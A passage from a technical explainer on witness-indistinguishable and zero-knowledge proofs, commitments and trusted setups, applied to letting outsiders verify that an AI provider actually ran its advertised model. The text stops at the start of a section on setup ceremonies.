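# Witness-indistinguishable proofs and verification without trusted setup: what they can and cannot do for checking AI outputs

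## What an outsider needs in order to check a claim

A witness-indistinguishable proof is a cryptographic proof about secret data. Anyone can check it, but no checker can tell which of several possible secrets the prover used to make it. Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir introduced the idea in 1990. It guarantees less secrecy than a zero-knowledge proof, from which a checker learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The weaker guarantee lets cryptographers build it so that the prover sends a single message, nobody has to generate trustworthy parameters beforehand, and no accepted proof of a false claim exists. Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai (2006), in *Non-interactive Zaps and New Techniques for NIZK*, gave a much more efficient construction of this kind than earlier ones. Iovino, Rial and colleagues, in *(Universal) Unconditional Verifiability in E-Voting without Trusted Parties*, later used it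 to design elections in which the authority that counts the votes cannot prove a false result.

An AI developer, like an election authority, computes results from data it has reason to keep secret, and other people want to know whether those results are right. Suppose the developer runs a language model on its own computers and claims that the model gave output y on input x. An outsider, such as a customer, a regulator or a court, sees x and y but not the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine the model's behaviour. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what may have produced y instead: a smaller model, the advertised model with its numbers rounded more coarsely, a model with some layers skipped, or a stored answer to a similar request. Each of these saves the developer money, and outsiders can't detect it from the text alone if the developer does it only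 occasionally.

There is some evidence for the worry, but it comes only from resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, a Google model scored about 84% through the official interface but about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprint tests are probabilistic, and resellers are not developers, so these results don't show that a developer has swapped a model behind its own interface. But the researchers who wrote those 187 papers could not establish which model had answered them.

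### A system's own check and public evidence

The developer could respond by having its servers compare the loaded weights with a reference copy before each run, log the result and attach a signed receipt to every output. This check can be honest and useful inside the company, but an outsider still has only the company's word, because software that prints "verified" after an honest run can also print it after a dishonest one. Song points out that a signed receipt comes from the party under suspicion. The signature proves who made the claim, so the developer cannot disown it later, but not that the claim is true. The model name that an interface returns with each answer is even weaker evidence; *Ventor-QTest* (2026) treats it as metadata that the provider controls and can forge.

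Election specialists had this argument years earlier. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, considered voting machines that record votes only electronically. If the software is wrong, the records are wrong too, and a recount only reads them again. Rivest called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot change the outcome undetectably. His test is to imagine an adversary who can secretly replace any of the software, and ask whether that adversary could rig the election without fear of detection. The paper's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". To apply the test to a data centre, suppose somebody replaces all of the developer's software, including the parts that write the logs and sign the receipts. Outsiders have public evidence if they could still catch a false y; otherwise they are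 relying on a self-check.

Some evidence comes from outside the developer's software, but each source has limits. With trusted hardware, a chip attests to the program it ran, so the outsider has to trust the chip vendor's keys and firmware instead. Repeating the computation works only for someone who has the weights, the full context and the random seed. Audits that use only the returned text need no help from the provider. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) contrasts them with cryptographic schemes, which give stronger guarantees but require the provider to take part. Text-only audits can fail if the provider recognises them. *Ventor-QTest* describes a provider that sends likely test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. A cryptographic proof could avoid these difficulties if the developer agreed to produce it.

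### Statements, witnesses and soundness

A proof system starts from a relation, a set of pairs that a computer can quickly recognise. The first item in each pair is the statement, the public claim, and the second is the witness, secret data that makes the claim easy to check. For example, the statement might be that two graphs (networks of points and lines) are the same except for the names of their points, and the witness would be the renaming that turns one into the other. Anyone who has the renaming can confirm the claim quickly, but nobody knows a method that settles the question quickly for every pair of graphs without it. The prover holds the witness and produces the proof. The verifier sees the statement and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

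Completeness means that the verifier accepts any proof an honest prover makes from a valid witness. Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can do with a false statement, and it has three grades. Groth and colleagues define perfect soundness, the strongest grade, to mean that the verifier rejects every purported proof of a false statement with probability 1, no matter who wrote it or how long they computed. Ordinary written proofs in mathematics are sound in this sense.

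Statistical soundness leaves a small chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. *CS 594* (Block, 2026) shows where this chance comes from in a protocol for the two graphs. The prover renames the points of the second graph at random and sends the result, H. The verifier flips a coin to decide whether to ask for the renaming that turns the first graph into H or the one that turns the second graph into H. A prover who knows how the two graphs match can answer either request. If the graphs do not match, H can be a renaming of at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time. The chance of passing k rounds is then at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a trillion for 40 rounds, however much computing power the prover has.

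With computational soundness, false proofs may exist, but finding one would take more computation than any realistic adversary has. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, calls systems that permit this "arguments". Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, likewise says that an argument system is sound only against efficient provers, while a proof system is sound against all provers. Systems for language models are usually arguments, even when their designers call them proofs. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, considers only providers with limited computing time and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. The difference matters little while the assumptions hold, but someone who secretly finds a shortcut through one of those problems can make false proofs that pass verification.

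### Commitments

Both graphs in the example are public, but a developer's claim concerns weights that the outsider cannot see. A commitment can serve as a public stand-in for those weights. Zhandry and Zhang (2021), in *Notes for Lecture 10*, compare a commitment to a lockbox: the sender puts a value in, hands over the closed box, and can open it later with a key. The commitment is hiding if the closed box reveals nothing about the value, and binding if the sender cannot open it to a different value. A common way to make a commitment is to append a random string to the value and publish a hash of the result, which is a short digest that a fixed public function computes from data of any length.

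Hiding and binding have the same three grades as soundness, but no commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If a commitment reveals nothing about the value inside, it is equally likely to arise from every possible value. For each value, some random string therefore produces that same commitment, and a sender with unlimited computing power could find the string and open the commitment to any value. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) write in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* that the conflict persists even if each property may fail with negligible probability. They see an advantage in the stronger form of hiding, because a cheating sender has to break the binding while the protocol runs, using the computers available at the time, whereas someone who wants the secret can keep the commitment and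 wait for better ones.

For a claim about a model, there is a reason to lean the other way, which takes some notation to see. Write w for the weights, r for the random string, and c = Com(w; r) for the commitment, which the developer publishes. Let M be the model's public architecture, so that M(w, x) is the output that weights w give on the public input x. The statement consists of M, c, x and y, and it claims that some w and r exist for which

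c = Com(w; r) and M(w, x) = y.

The witness is the pair (w, r). The developer uses it to compute a proof π, and the outsider runs a public program Verify(M, c, x, y, π), which accepts or rejects the proof.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) uses essentially this setting. It makes M(w, x) repeatable by using integer arithmetic with public rounding rules, public lookup tables for the harder functions, and a public seed for the random choice of words. Production systems use floating point, and Song warns that their outputs can differ from the integer version's, in which case an honest provider has nothing it can prove. So far this setting is limited to research. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed four vendors and found none that sells such proofs.

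The problem is that the statement claims only that "some w and r exist". If c is perfectly hiding, every possible w opens it, so the statement is true for any y that any weights would produce from x. Even a perfectly sound proof of it would rule out almost no outputs. Hash commitments have much the same defect in principle. A hash is far shorter than the weights, so enormous numbers of different weights share each c, although nobody can find a second set. Systems that use hash commitments therefore aim for knowledge soundness, a stronger property that requires the developer to hold a suitable witness. Perfect soundness has its full value only when c is perfectly binding, which requires a different commitment for each possible set of weights. A model with 30 billion one-byte weights that could take any values therefore needs a commitment of at least 30 gigabytes, whereas a typical hash takes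 32 bytes.

### Setups and how to do without them

How strongly a commitment binds can also depend on who generated its public key. In the scheme of Groth and colleagues, one kind of key makes every commitment perfectly binding, and another makes every commitment perfectly hiding. Whoever generates a hiding key can keep a trapdoor, which is secret information for opening commitments to any value. If a standard hardness assumption holds, no efficient observer can tell the two kinds of key apart, so an outsider who simply receives a key from the developer cannot know whether it is the binding kind.

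The usual remedy is a trusted setup, in which someone all sides trust generates the public parameters honestly and keeps no trapdoor. The prover and verifier then share these parameters, called the common reference string. Sometimes a participant can generate the string. Iovino and colleagues give the example of encryption, where the receiver may do so because it can read the messages anyway. An election authority may not, because it has to prove the tally, and an AI developer has the same conflict of interest.

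*Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) proposes a different aid, the random oracle, which is a perfectly random public function that everyone, including cheaters, can query. The designer proves the system secure assuming this function exists, then replaces it with a concrete hash function. The proof does not cover the replacement, so the security of the resulting system must be taken on trust. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) constructs schemes that are secure with the oracle but insecure with every concrete function, though it calls these schemes unnatural and does not claim that schemes in the literature fail this way.

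The random oracle matters here mainly because of the Fiat-Shamir transform, which turns an interactive proof into a single message. In the graph protocol, the verifier contributes only coin flips. To replace them, the prover prepares the renamed graphs for all k rounds at once, hashes them, and uses k bits of the hash as the flips. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks the answers. This weakens soundness, because a cheating prover can guess the k bits, prepare graphs to suit the guess, hash them, and retry in private until the guess is right. That takes about 2^k attempts on average, so 40 rounds, which are ample in a live exchange, could be beaten with about a trillion attempts. Many more rounds make the attack infeasible but not impossible, so Iovino and colleagues count Fiat-Shamir systems as sound only against provers with limited computing time.

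A system in the plain model uses no setup, shared string or random oracle. The one-message witness-indistinguishable proof of Groth and colleagues works in this model and has perfect soundness.

### Evidence that anyone can check

Live coin flips convince only the verifier who flipped them, because someone who reads the transcript later cannot rule out that the two participants agreed on the flips in advance. A one-message proof can convince every reader, so it suits what voting researchers call universal verifiability. In the wording of *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), this means anyone can check whether an outcome corresponds to the votes. In *SoK*, Cortier, Galindo and colleagues (2016) describe a judge who typically uses only public information, so any voter or observer can act as the judge.

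Everyone has to see the same public information. In the voting scheme of Iovino and colleagues, no false tally can pass, but people who did not take part can rely on this only if they trust the public bulletin board that lists the ballots. Even with a perfect proof, errors elsewhere in the procedure can go undetected. Cortier and colleagues consider a zero chance of undetected error too strong a requirement for almost all voting protocols, because some voters never check whether their ballot reached the board.

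The commitment c also needs a bulletin board, because a developer could otherwise show different commitments to different customers. In *Sable* (2026), a registry publishes the commitment along with the model's release. Anyone can recompute c from open weights, but if the weights are secret, outsiders have to accept c without that check. The proof π doesn't fill this gap, because it links the output y to c and not to the name under which the developer sells the model.

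An outsider therefore needs to know exactly what a scheme proves, what they must trust, and what stays hidden. Recent systems differ considerably on these points. *Sable* is designed to prove the output exact to the last bit, whereas under Song's default settings a provider could skip steps that account for just under half of the total computation and still pass. *NanoZK* relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute and on nobody being able to find collisions in its hash function. The systems that Gong and colleagues consider hide the weights and publish the architecture, while Song tries to hide most of the architecture as well. The proofs in *Sable* are not zero-knowledge and expose parts of the computation, so a company that used them for a secret model would end up revealing the model.

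## Witness indistinguishability compared with zero-knowledge

A proof that is not zero-knowledge may reveal a great deal, as the *Sable* proofs do, or almost nothing. Witness indistinguishability (WI) is a precise guarantee weaker than zero-knowledge, and how much it protects depends on both the statement and the proof system. Feige and Shamir's *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* proposed WI as a replacement for zero-knowledge in schemes where several sessions may overlap, because the overlap can break zero-knowledge but not WI.

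### Zero-knowledge and the simulator

Proofs usually convey more than the truth of their conclusions. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, where the obvious way to show that a solution exists is to write it down, which spoils the puzzle. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) says that a proof conveys nothing extra if the verifier could have produced the whole conversation without the prover.

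Take a true statement s, a witness w for it, and a verifier V* that may break the rules but must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the length of s. Let h be any information V* had beforehand. The view of V* is everything it sees in the session: s, h, its own coin flips and the prover's messages. A proof system with prover P is zero-knowledge if for every such V* there is an efficient algorithm Sim, the simulator, such that for every true s, every witness w and every h

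Sim(s, h) ≈ View of V*(h) in a session with P(w) about s.

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial as s gets longer. Sim never receives w, so V* could have worked out anything it can learn from its view by running Sim instead. The zero-knowledge is perfect if the two sides have exactly the same distribution, and statistical if even a test with unlimited computing power has only a negligible advantage. Block (2026), in *Lecture 12*, counts roughly 24 variants, depending on choices like these.

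Some variants of zero-knowledge cover only verifiers that follow the rules, which can be a serious gap. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a protocol in which the prover tells the verifier which numbers on a list are squares modulo N, meaning that they leave the same remainder on division by N as some whole number's square. An honest verifier has built the list itself and already knows the answers. A dishonest one can add the number 42 to the list and learn whether it is a square modulo N, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently when N is large and its factors are secret. The definition includes the extra information h for a similar reason, to cover a verifier that remembers earlier sessions. This makes it possible to prove that zero-knowledge still holds when sessions run one after another.

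### An example with square roots

Modulo 77, the number 4 has four square roots: 2, 9, 68 and 75. For example, 9² = 81 = 77 + 4. The roots form two pairs, because 75 is −2 and 68 is −9 modulo 77. One root from each pair is enough to factor 77, since 9² − 2² = (9 − 2)(9 + 2) = 7 × 11. Two roots from the same pair don't help, because they add up to 77. Anyone can factor 77, but if N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, no publicly known method can factor N in practice, so nobody without the primes can find roots from both pairs.

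Suppose the statement is "4 is a square modulo 77" and the prover knows one root, w. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, run by such a prover, each round has three steps:

1. The prover picks a random r that shares no factor with 77 and sends u = r².
2. The verifier flips a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1.
3. On 0 the prover sends r, and the verifier checks that its square is u. On 1 the prover sends r × w, and the verifier checks that its square is 4u.

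If 4 were not a square, u and 4u could not both be squares, so a cheating prover would fail each round with probability at least one half.

The simulator guesses the coin before it chooses u. If it guesses 0, it picks a random v and sets u = v². If it guesses 1, it picks a random v and sets u = v²/4, so that v is a root of 4u. It then sends u to V*. If V* replies with the guessed bit, the simulator answers with v. Otherwise it restarts the round. Since u is a random square in both cases, V* cannot tell what the simulator guessed, and the simulator needs two attempts per round on average. It produces exactly the distribution of a real session and never uses a root of 4.

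### Two witnesses for one statement

The definition of WI has no simulator. In Feige and Shamir's version, a proof system is witness indistinguishable if for every efficient V*, every h, every sufficiently long statement s and every two witnesses w₁ and w₂ for s

View of V*(h) with P(w₁) ≈ View of V*(h) with P(w₂).

Since h can be anything, this must hold even if V* already knows both witnesses. In a one-message proof V* sends nothing, so the condition requires only that proofs π made from w₁ be indistinguishable from proofs made from w₂.

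The square-root protocol satisfies the condition perfectly. Suppose a prover who knows the root 2 picks r = 5. It sends 25, receives a 1 and answers 10. The check succeeds because 10² and 4 × 25 are both 100. A prover who knows the root 9 sends the same two messages if it picks r = 61, because 61² = 3721 leaves the remainder 25 and 61 × 9 = 549 leaves the remainder 10. For the roots 68 and 75, the matching choices of r are 16 and 72. The four choices are equally likely, so the messages 25 and 10 carry no information about which root the prover knows. If the coin shows 0, the answer is r, which does not depend on the root.

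That this protocol is both zero-knowledge and WI is no coincidence. Katz, Horvitz and colleagues (2004), in *Lecture 21*, give a short proof that zero-knowledge implies WI. The simulator has no witness, so its output cannot depend on which one the prover holds:

View with P(w₁) ≈ Sim(s, h) ≈ View with P(w₂).

A test that told the two ends apart would have to tell one end from the middle, which zero-knowledge rules out.

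This argument has a gap for one-message proofs that rely on a shared random string. A test might accept proofs made with w₁ more often on half of the possible strings, and proofs made with w₂ more often on the other half. Averaged over all strings, these differences would cancel, so the test might not distinguish simulated proofs from real ones, yet on any particular string it would help identify the witness. Feige and Shamir closed the gap with a second test that is given both witnesses. It makes many sample proofs on the string at hand, estimates which witness's proofs the original test accepts more often, and reverses the verdict where necessary. The differences then add up instead of cancelling, and the combined test would break zero-knowledge. This works only if the honest prover is efficient, because the second test has to run it.

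Like zero-knowledge, WI comes in stronger forms. In *A Hidden-Bits Approach to Black-Box Statistical ZAPs from LWE*, Bradley, Lu and colleagues construct two-message arguments in which even a verifier with unlimited computing power cannot tell which witness the prover used, though soundness holds only against efficient provers.

### Statements with a single witness

WI does not imply zero-knowledge. The definition compares two witnesses for the same statement, so if there is only one, every proof system is WI, including one in which the prover publishes the witness. Katz and colleagues give an example using a one-way permutation, a function f that permutes the strings of each length and is easy to compute but hard to invert. For a given string t, the statement to be proved is that the string f maps to t begins with a 0. That string is the only witness, and the prover sends it. The proof is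 WI, but it gives the verifier an inverse of t that the verifier could not have computed, so no efficient simulator exists.

Statements about discrete logarithms often have only one witness. Modulo 23, the powers of 2 take 11 different values before they repeat. One of these is 9, since 2⁵ = 32 = 23 + 9, and no other exponent from 0 to 10 gives 9. Block describes Schnorr's protocol for proving knowledge of such an exponent. The prover picks a random k and sends 2^k, the verifier replies with a random number e, and the prover answers with k + 5e modulo 11. The verifier can check the answer without knowing the exponent, because it knows 9, which equals 2⁵ modulo 23. There are good reasons to think that this reveals little about the exponent, but WI is not one of them, because with only one witness, a prover who announced "5" would also satisfy WI.

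*Witness-Indistinguishability and SZK Arguments for NP* (Rosen, 2019) describes Okamoto's protocol, which avoids the problem by changing the statement. The protocol adds a second base, say 3, and a witness for the number 9 is now any pair (a, b) with 3^a × 2^b = 9 modulo 23. There are 11 such pairs, among them (0, 5), (1, 8) and (2, 0), and the protocol's messages are equally likely under all of them. Anyone who finds two pairs can compute the exponent that links the bases. For example, (0, 5) and (2, 0) give 3² = 2⁵, and hence 3 = 2⁸. In a large group where nobody can compute that exponent, a prover who has one pair cannot find another.

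Designers cannot always give a statement several witnesses. Iovino and colleagues say that building on one-message WI proofs is usually very difficult. The need for several witnesses per statement is a large part of the difficulty. An AI developer that publishes a perfectly binding commitment to its weights has this problem, because only one set of weights can open the commitment.

### What WI may leak, and witness hiding

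Rosen gives an equivalent definition, in which a proof system is WI if and only if every V* has a simulator with unlimited computing power. The simulator can search for a witness and run the honest prover with it, and by WI the result looks the same as a session with the real prover. A WI proof may therefore leak anything that someone with unlimited computing power could compute from the statement, which can include the secret the prover wants to protect.

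A WI proof may leak whatever all the witnesses have in common. Suppose that a witness for "4 is a square modulo 77" must consist of a root and the prime factors of 77. There are four roots, so there are several witnesses, but each of them contains 7 and 11. A prover can publish 7 and 11 and remain WI, since it would have published the same numbers with any other witness. With a large N in place of 77, the verifier could then use the published factors to compute all four roots. So a statement needs several witnesses that differ in the part that needs protection.

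Many applications need a guarantee that the verifier cannot come away with a witness. Feige and Shamir called this property witness hiding. Its definition uses a generator, an algorithm that produces random statements together with witnesses. A proof system is witness hiding for that generator if, for every efficient verifier V*, the chance that V* outputs a valid witness after a session is at most negligibly higher than the chance that some efficient algorithm does so using V* and the generator but no prover. The definition allows the prover to give its witness away on some statements, provided the generator almost never produces them. It also protects only complete witnesses, so partial information may leak. Feige and Shamir left open whether WI protocols hide, for example, individual bits.

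Witness hiding is enough for an identification scheme, in which Alice proves who she is by proving that she knows a secret, because an attacker would need a complete witness to impersonate her later. Witness hiding also suits digital signatures, which cannot be zero-knowledge because a simulator that produced valid signatures without the private key could be used to forge signatures.

WI implies witness hiding if the statement has at least two independent witnesses. In the case of square roots, if a cheating verifier could learn a root from a session, anyone could use that verifier to factor N. They would pick a random number, square it, and play the prover against the verifier, using the number as the root. The verifier would then output a root of the same square. By WI, that root cannot depend on which root the prover used, so with probability at least one half it belongs to the other pair,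 and the two roots together yield a factor. If factoring N is infeasible, no such verifier can exist. The argument fails for the altered statement above, because there one cannot play the prover without already knowing the factors.

Most hard problems do not naturally have independent witnesses, so Feige and Shamir showed how to create them. The prover takes two random instances of the problem, keeps the solution to only one, and proves that it can solve at least one of the two. If a cheating verifier could extract a solution from such proofs, someone with an unsolved instance could generate a second instance with a known solution, shuffle the two, and act as the prover using the known solution. Because the verifier cannot tell which solution is in use, about half of the solutions it extracts would be for the unsolved instance.

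It is less settled whether WI protocols hide the witness when each statement has only one. Haitner, Rosen and Shaltiel (2009), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Arthur-Merlin Witness Hiding Protocols*, showed that black-box techniques, which use an attacker only by running it, cannot prove witness hiding for some standard protocols in this case. This limits how security can be proved but is not an attack on the protocols. Deng, Song and colleagues (2017), in *On the Security of Classic Protocols for Unique Witness Relations*, later found conditions on the distribution of statements under which the classic WI protocols do hide a unique witness. A designer using this result has to check that their statements meet those conditions.

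### Many sessions at once

A single round of an interactive proof often has only a small chance of catching a cheater, so the two parties have to repeat it. In a zero-knowledge protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, the prover shows that the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover commits to the colours, the verifier picks a line, and the prover opens the commitments for its two ends. If the graph has 1,000 lines, a cheater can escape each round with probability 999/1000, and it takes about 28,000 rounds to push the chance of escaping them all below one in a trillion. Running the rounds one after another preserves zero-knowledge but takes far too long, while running them in parallel takes only three messages in total.

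A zero-knowledge protocol can stop being zero-knowledge when sessions run in parallel. Feige and Shamir showed this with a protocol built as a counterexample. The prover knows the discrete logarithm w of a public number, and the verifier starts by trying to guess w. If the guess is correct, the verifier sends 1 and proves in zero-knowledge that it knows w, and the prover then sends w. Otherwise the verifier sends 0, and the prover proves in zero-knowledge that it knows w. A single session is safe because the prover reveals w only to a verifier that has just shown it knows w. But a verifier can open two sessions, send 0 in one and 1 in the other, and relay the messages between them. The proof from the 0 session then convinces the prover in the 1 session that the verifier knows w, so that prover sends w.

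That protocol is artificial, and for a long time it was unclear whether natural protocols also stop being zero-knowledge when repeated in parallel. The usual simulator stops working because it has to guess the verifier's choices in advance, which would take about 2^k attempts for k parallel rounds of the square-root protocol, but a cleverer simulator might still have existed. *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021) proved that parallel repetition of the colouring protocol is not zero-knowledge, assuming that learning with errors, a standard problem about noisy linear equations, is hard. Oded Goldreich, in *Oded's comments*, points out that the conjecture this refuted is vague unless it specifies the protocol's commitment scheme. Rosen reports work from 2019 that reaches the same conclusion for the square-root protocol under the same assumption.

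These results use the Fiat-Shamir transform. A dishonest verifier computes its challenges by hashing the prover's first messages. This gives it a one-message proof that it can show to others and could not have made alone. The parallel square-root protocol still hides the root, but it lets a dishonest verifier obtain such a proof.

WI survives parallel sessions. Consider two sessions about the same statement and change the witnesses one at a time:

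(w₁, w₁) → (w₁, w₂) → (w₂, w₂).

If a verifier could tell the first situation from the last, it could detect at least one of the two changes, each of which affects only one session. The prover's witness stays the same in the other session, and since WI must hold even against verifiers that know the witnesses, the verifier could play that prover's part itself. It could then detect a change of witness in a single session, which WI forbids. With k sessions there are k changes, each with a negligible effect. Feige and Shamir extend the argument to sessions of different protocols, interleaved in any order, with any number of participants conspiring. An authority can therefore publish thousands of WI proofs without their number revealing which witness it used.

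Witness hiding on its own is not preserved when sessions run in parallel, as the discrete-logarithm protocol shows. That protocol remains witness indistinguishable (WI), but only because the logarithm is the sole witness. Designers therefore prove WI for the combined sessions and derive witness hiding at the end, a step that again requires independent witnesses.

### Adding a second witness

The standard repair for a statement with too few witnesses is to prove the weaker statement "the claim is true OR a side fact is true". An honest prover uses a witness for the claim. In the security argument, an imaginary prover uses a witness for the side fact instead, and by WI no verifier can tell the difference. The imaginary prover can serve as a simulator because it doesn't need the claim's witness. Ilango traces this "OR proof" to *Multiple noninteractive zero knowledge proofs under general assumptions*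 (Feige, Lapidot and Shamir, 1999). The side fact must be one that a cheating prover cannot use to get a false claim accepted.

In Feige, Lapidot and Shamir's construction, the side fact is that a shared random string is an output of a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random to every efficient test. If the seed has n bits and the output 2n, at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings are outputs. The side fact is therefore false for a truly random string except with probability at most 2^−n, so a valid proof establishes the claim. The simulator picks a seed, uses the generator's output as the shared string, and proves the side fact with the seed. No efficient verifier can tell that the string was not random. Because the underlying proofs are WI, many provers can use the same string. In the earlier schemes that Feige and Shamir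 discuss, zero-knowledge failed once more than a small number of provers did so.

In an interactive protocol, the side fact can even be true, as long as the prover cannot find a witness for it. Rosen presents a construction of this kind by Feige and Shamir. The verifier picks two secrets, applies a one-way function to each, sends the results, and gives a WI proof that it knows at least one of the secrets. The prover then proves "the claim is true, or I know one of your secrets". To prove a false claim, it would have to invert the one-way function. The simulator rewinds the verifier and reruns it with different challenges, extracts one of the secrets from its answers, and uses that secret as the witness. This turns WI proofs into a zero-knowledge argument with a small, fixed number of messages.

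Feige and Shamir use a similar OR statement for signatures. The signer's public key commits to two secret keys for a pseudorandom function. A signature on a message contains the function's value under both keys and a WI proof that at least one of the values is correct. The security argument constructs an algorithm that has only one of the keys. This algorithm can still sign messages, because the WI proof needs only one key, and it can use a successful forger to predict the function's value under the key it lacks.

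Each of these side facts weakens soundness. The shared string may happen to be an output of the generator, and a prover with unlimited time could find the verifier's secrets. Neither risk is acceptable in a one-message proof with perfect soundness and no setup. If the side fact has a witness, then some false claim has a proof that would be accepted, even if nobody can find it. But without such a witness, the imaginary prover has nothing to use in place of the real secret. One solution is to find a statement that has several independent witnesses and always implies the claim. The "two out of three" statement in the voting scheme of Iovino and colleagues is an example. Ilango instead keeps the OR proof and chooses a side fact that is always false but has no short refutation in a given logical system. Security then depends on how hard the side fact is to refute.

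## Why one-message zero-knowledge needs a setup, and how setups fail

A prover that sends one message and uses no setup can achieve WI but not zero-knowledge, except for claims that are easy to check without a proof. Goldreich and Oren proved this in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (1994) by showing that the simulator could be used to test whether a claim is true. Designers who want zero-knowledge in one message therefore add either a shared string or a hash function treated as perfectly random. Both additions have let people prove false statements.

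### The simulator as a test for truth

Consider again statements of the form "t is a square modulo N", which nobody knows how to decide efficiently when the factors of N are large and secret. Suppose someone found a one-message zero-knowledge proof for them that needs no setup. Anyone could then use its simulator to decide whether t is a square:

1. Run the simulator on the statement. It outputs a proof π and the coin flips r that the verifier supposedly made.
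2. Throw r away and flip new coins.
3. Run the verifier's check on π with the new coins. Conclude that t is a square if the check accepts, and that it is not if the check rejects.

If t is a square, an honest proof passes with almost any coins, because the prover sends it without seeing them. The simulated proof must pass almost as often, since otherwise the check would be an efficient way to distinguish simulated proofs from real ones. If t is not a square, any π has only a small chance of passing, by soundness. The procedure is therefore almost always right, and it is efficient because the simulator and the verifier are.

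The new coins are necessary because the definition of zero-knowledge doesn't restrict what the simulator does with a false statement. The simulator might choose r first and then fit π to it, as the simulator for the square-root protocol guesses the coin before choosing its first message.

Goldreich and Oren conclude that one-message zero-knowledge proofs exist only for problems in BPP, the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve by flipping coins, with a small chance of error. Their proof builds such an algorithm from the simulator for an honest verifier, so the result holds even if zero-knowledge covers only verifiers that follow the rules. They also extend their results to arguments. Adding a second message, a question that the verifier sends first, does not help if zero-knowledge has to hold against verifiers with extra information h. The algorithm then computes the question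 as an honest verifier would, gives it to the simulator as h, and withholds the coins used to compute it.

The theorem doesn't rule out WI proofs because the simulator in Rosen's equivalent definition has unlimited computing power, so it can't be used as a fast test.

### Perfect soundness makes interaction useless

Adding more messages does not help if the proof system must be perfectly sound. The simulator for the square-root protocol can produce accepting sessions even about a number that is not a square, because it only has to guess the verifier's coins. This is consistent with statistical soundness, since a cheating prover who guessed the coins correctly could have the same session with a real verifier. In a perfectly sound system, no accepting session about a false statement exists, so no simulator can output one. On true statements, the simulator must output accepting sessions almost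 every time. Running it once and checking whether the session is accepting would therefore decide whether the statement is true, and would never mistake a false statement for a true one.

Ilango gives a shorter argument. A perfectly sound verifier rejects false statements however its coins land, so it stays sound if they are all fixed to zero. The prover can then work out every question in advance and send all the answers in one message, so the one-message theorem applies. The square-root protocol needs random coins, because if the coin always showed 0, the prover would only have to send a random number's square and then the number, which anyone can do.

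A zero-knowledge proof for a hard problem must have some chance of error, because the simulator produces the rare sessions in which a cheating prover would have succeeded.

### A shared string that the simulator can choose

The theorem doesn't apply when there is a common reference string, because the simulator can then choose the string as well as the proof. In real use, someone generates the string σ honestly, and the prover then makes a proof π that refers to it. The simulator produces both σ and π, and it may generate σ together with a trapdoor as long as no efficient test can distinguish σ from an honestly generated one.

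The test for truth now fails. Given a false statement, the simulator may well output a σ and a π that pass the check without violating soundness, which covers only honestly generated strings. Replacing σ with a new string, as one could replace the verifier's coins, doesn't fix the test. An honest prover sends π without having seen the coins, but it makes π for one particular σ, and the proof may be worthless with another.

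Anyone who generates the string has the same freedom. In the construction of Feige, Lapidot and Shamir, an organisation could, like the simulator, publish an output of the pseudorandom generator as the string and keep the seed. It could then prove anything it liked, and no efficient observer could tell that the string was not random.

In *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (2016), Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro asked whether a better design could avoid this. They call a system subversion-sound if even an adversary who generates σ cannot efficiently find a false statement and a proof of it that passes verification. They proved that, unless the relation is trivial, no system can be both subversion-sound and zero-knowledge, even if zero-knowledge only has to hold when σ is generated honestly.

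The argument again uses the simulator to test whether a statement is true. The simulator generates σ and then a proof π of the statement, and the verifier checks π. If the statement is true, the verifier accepts, because it would accept a real proof and zero-knowledge makes simulated proofs indistinguishable from real ones. If the statement is false and the verifier still accepts, then an adversary could have run the same steps to produce a string and an accepted proof of a false statement, which subversion soundness forbids. The test is therefore reliable for every statement that somebody could efficiently generate (with its witness, if the statement is true), and this is what Bellare and colleagues mean by a trivial relation.

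WI avoids this conflict because a one-message WI proof without setup has no string to corrupt. It stays sound and witness-indistinguishable whoever the adversary is. Bellare and colleagues use the construction of Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai to show that this combination is possible. They also build a system that stays zero-knowledge under a corrupted string and is sound under an honest one, but it needs a strong assumption about what an adversary must know to produce certain numbers.

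For claims about a secret model, someone other than the developer would have to generate the string, and it is hard to find anyone suitable. If a regulator generates it, the regulator can rely on the proofs, but other outsiders have to trust that the regulator has not given the trapdoor to the developer. The developer also takes a risk, because in some systems whoever holds the trapdoor can extract the witness from an honest proof, and here the witness includes the model's weights.

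Corrupted parameters have made it into standards before. Bellare and colleagues give the example of Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and that became both a US and an international standard. Its parameters include two points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knows the number linking them can predict the generator's output. Two researchers pointed this out in 2007, and the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". Documents leaked in 2013 showed that Dual EC was part of a systematic effort to subvert standards.

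### Ceremonies

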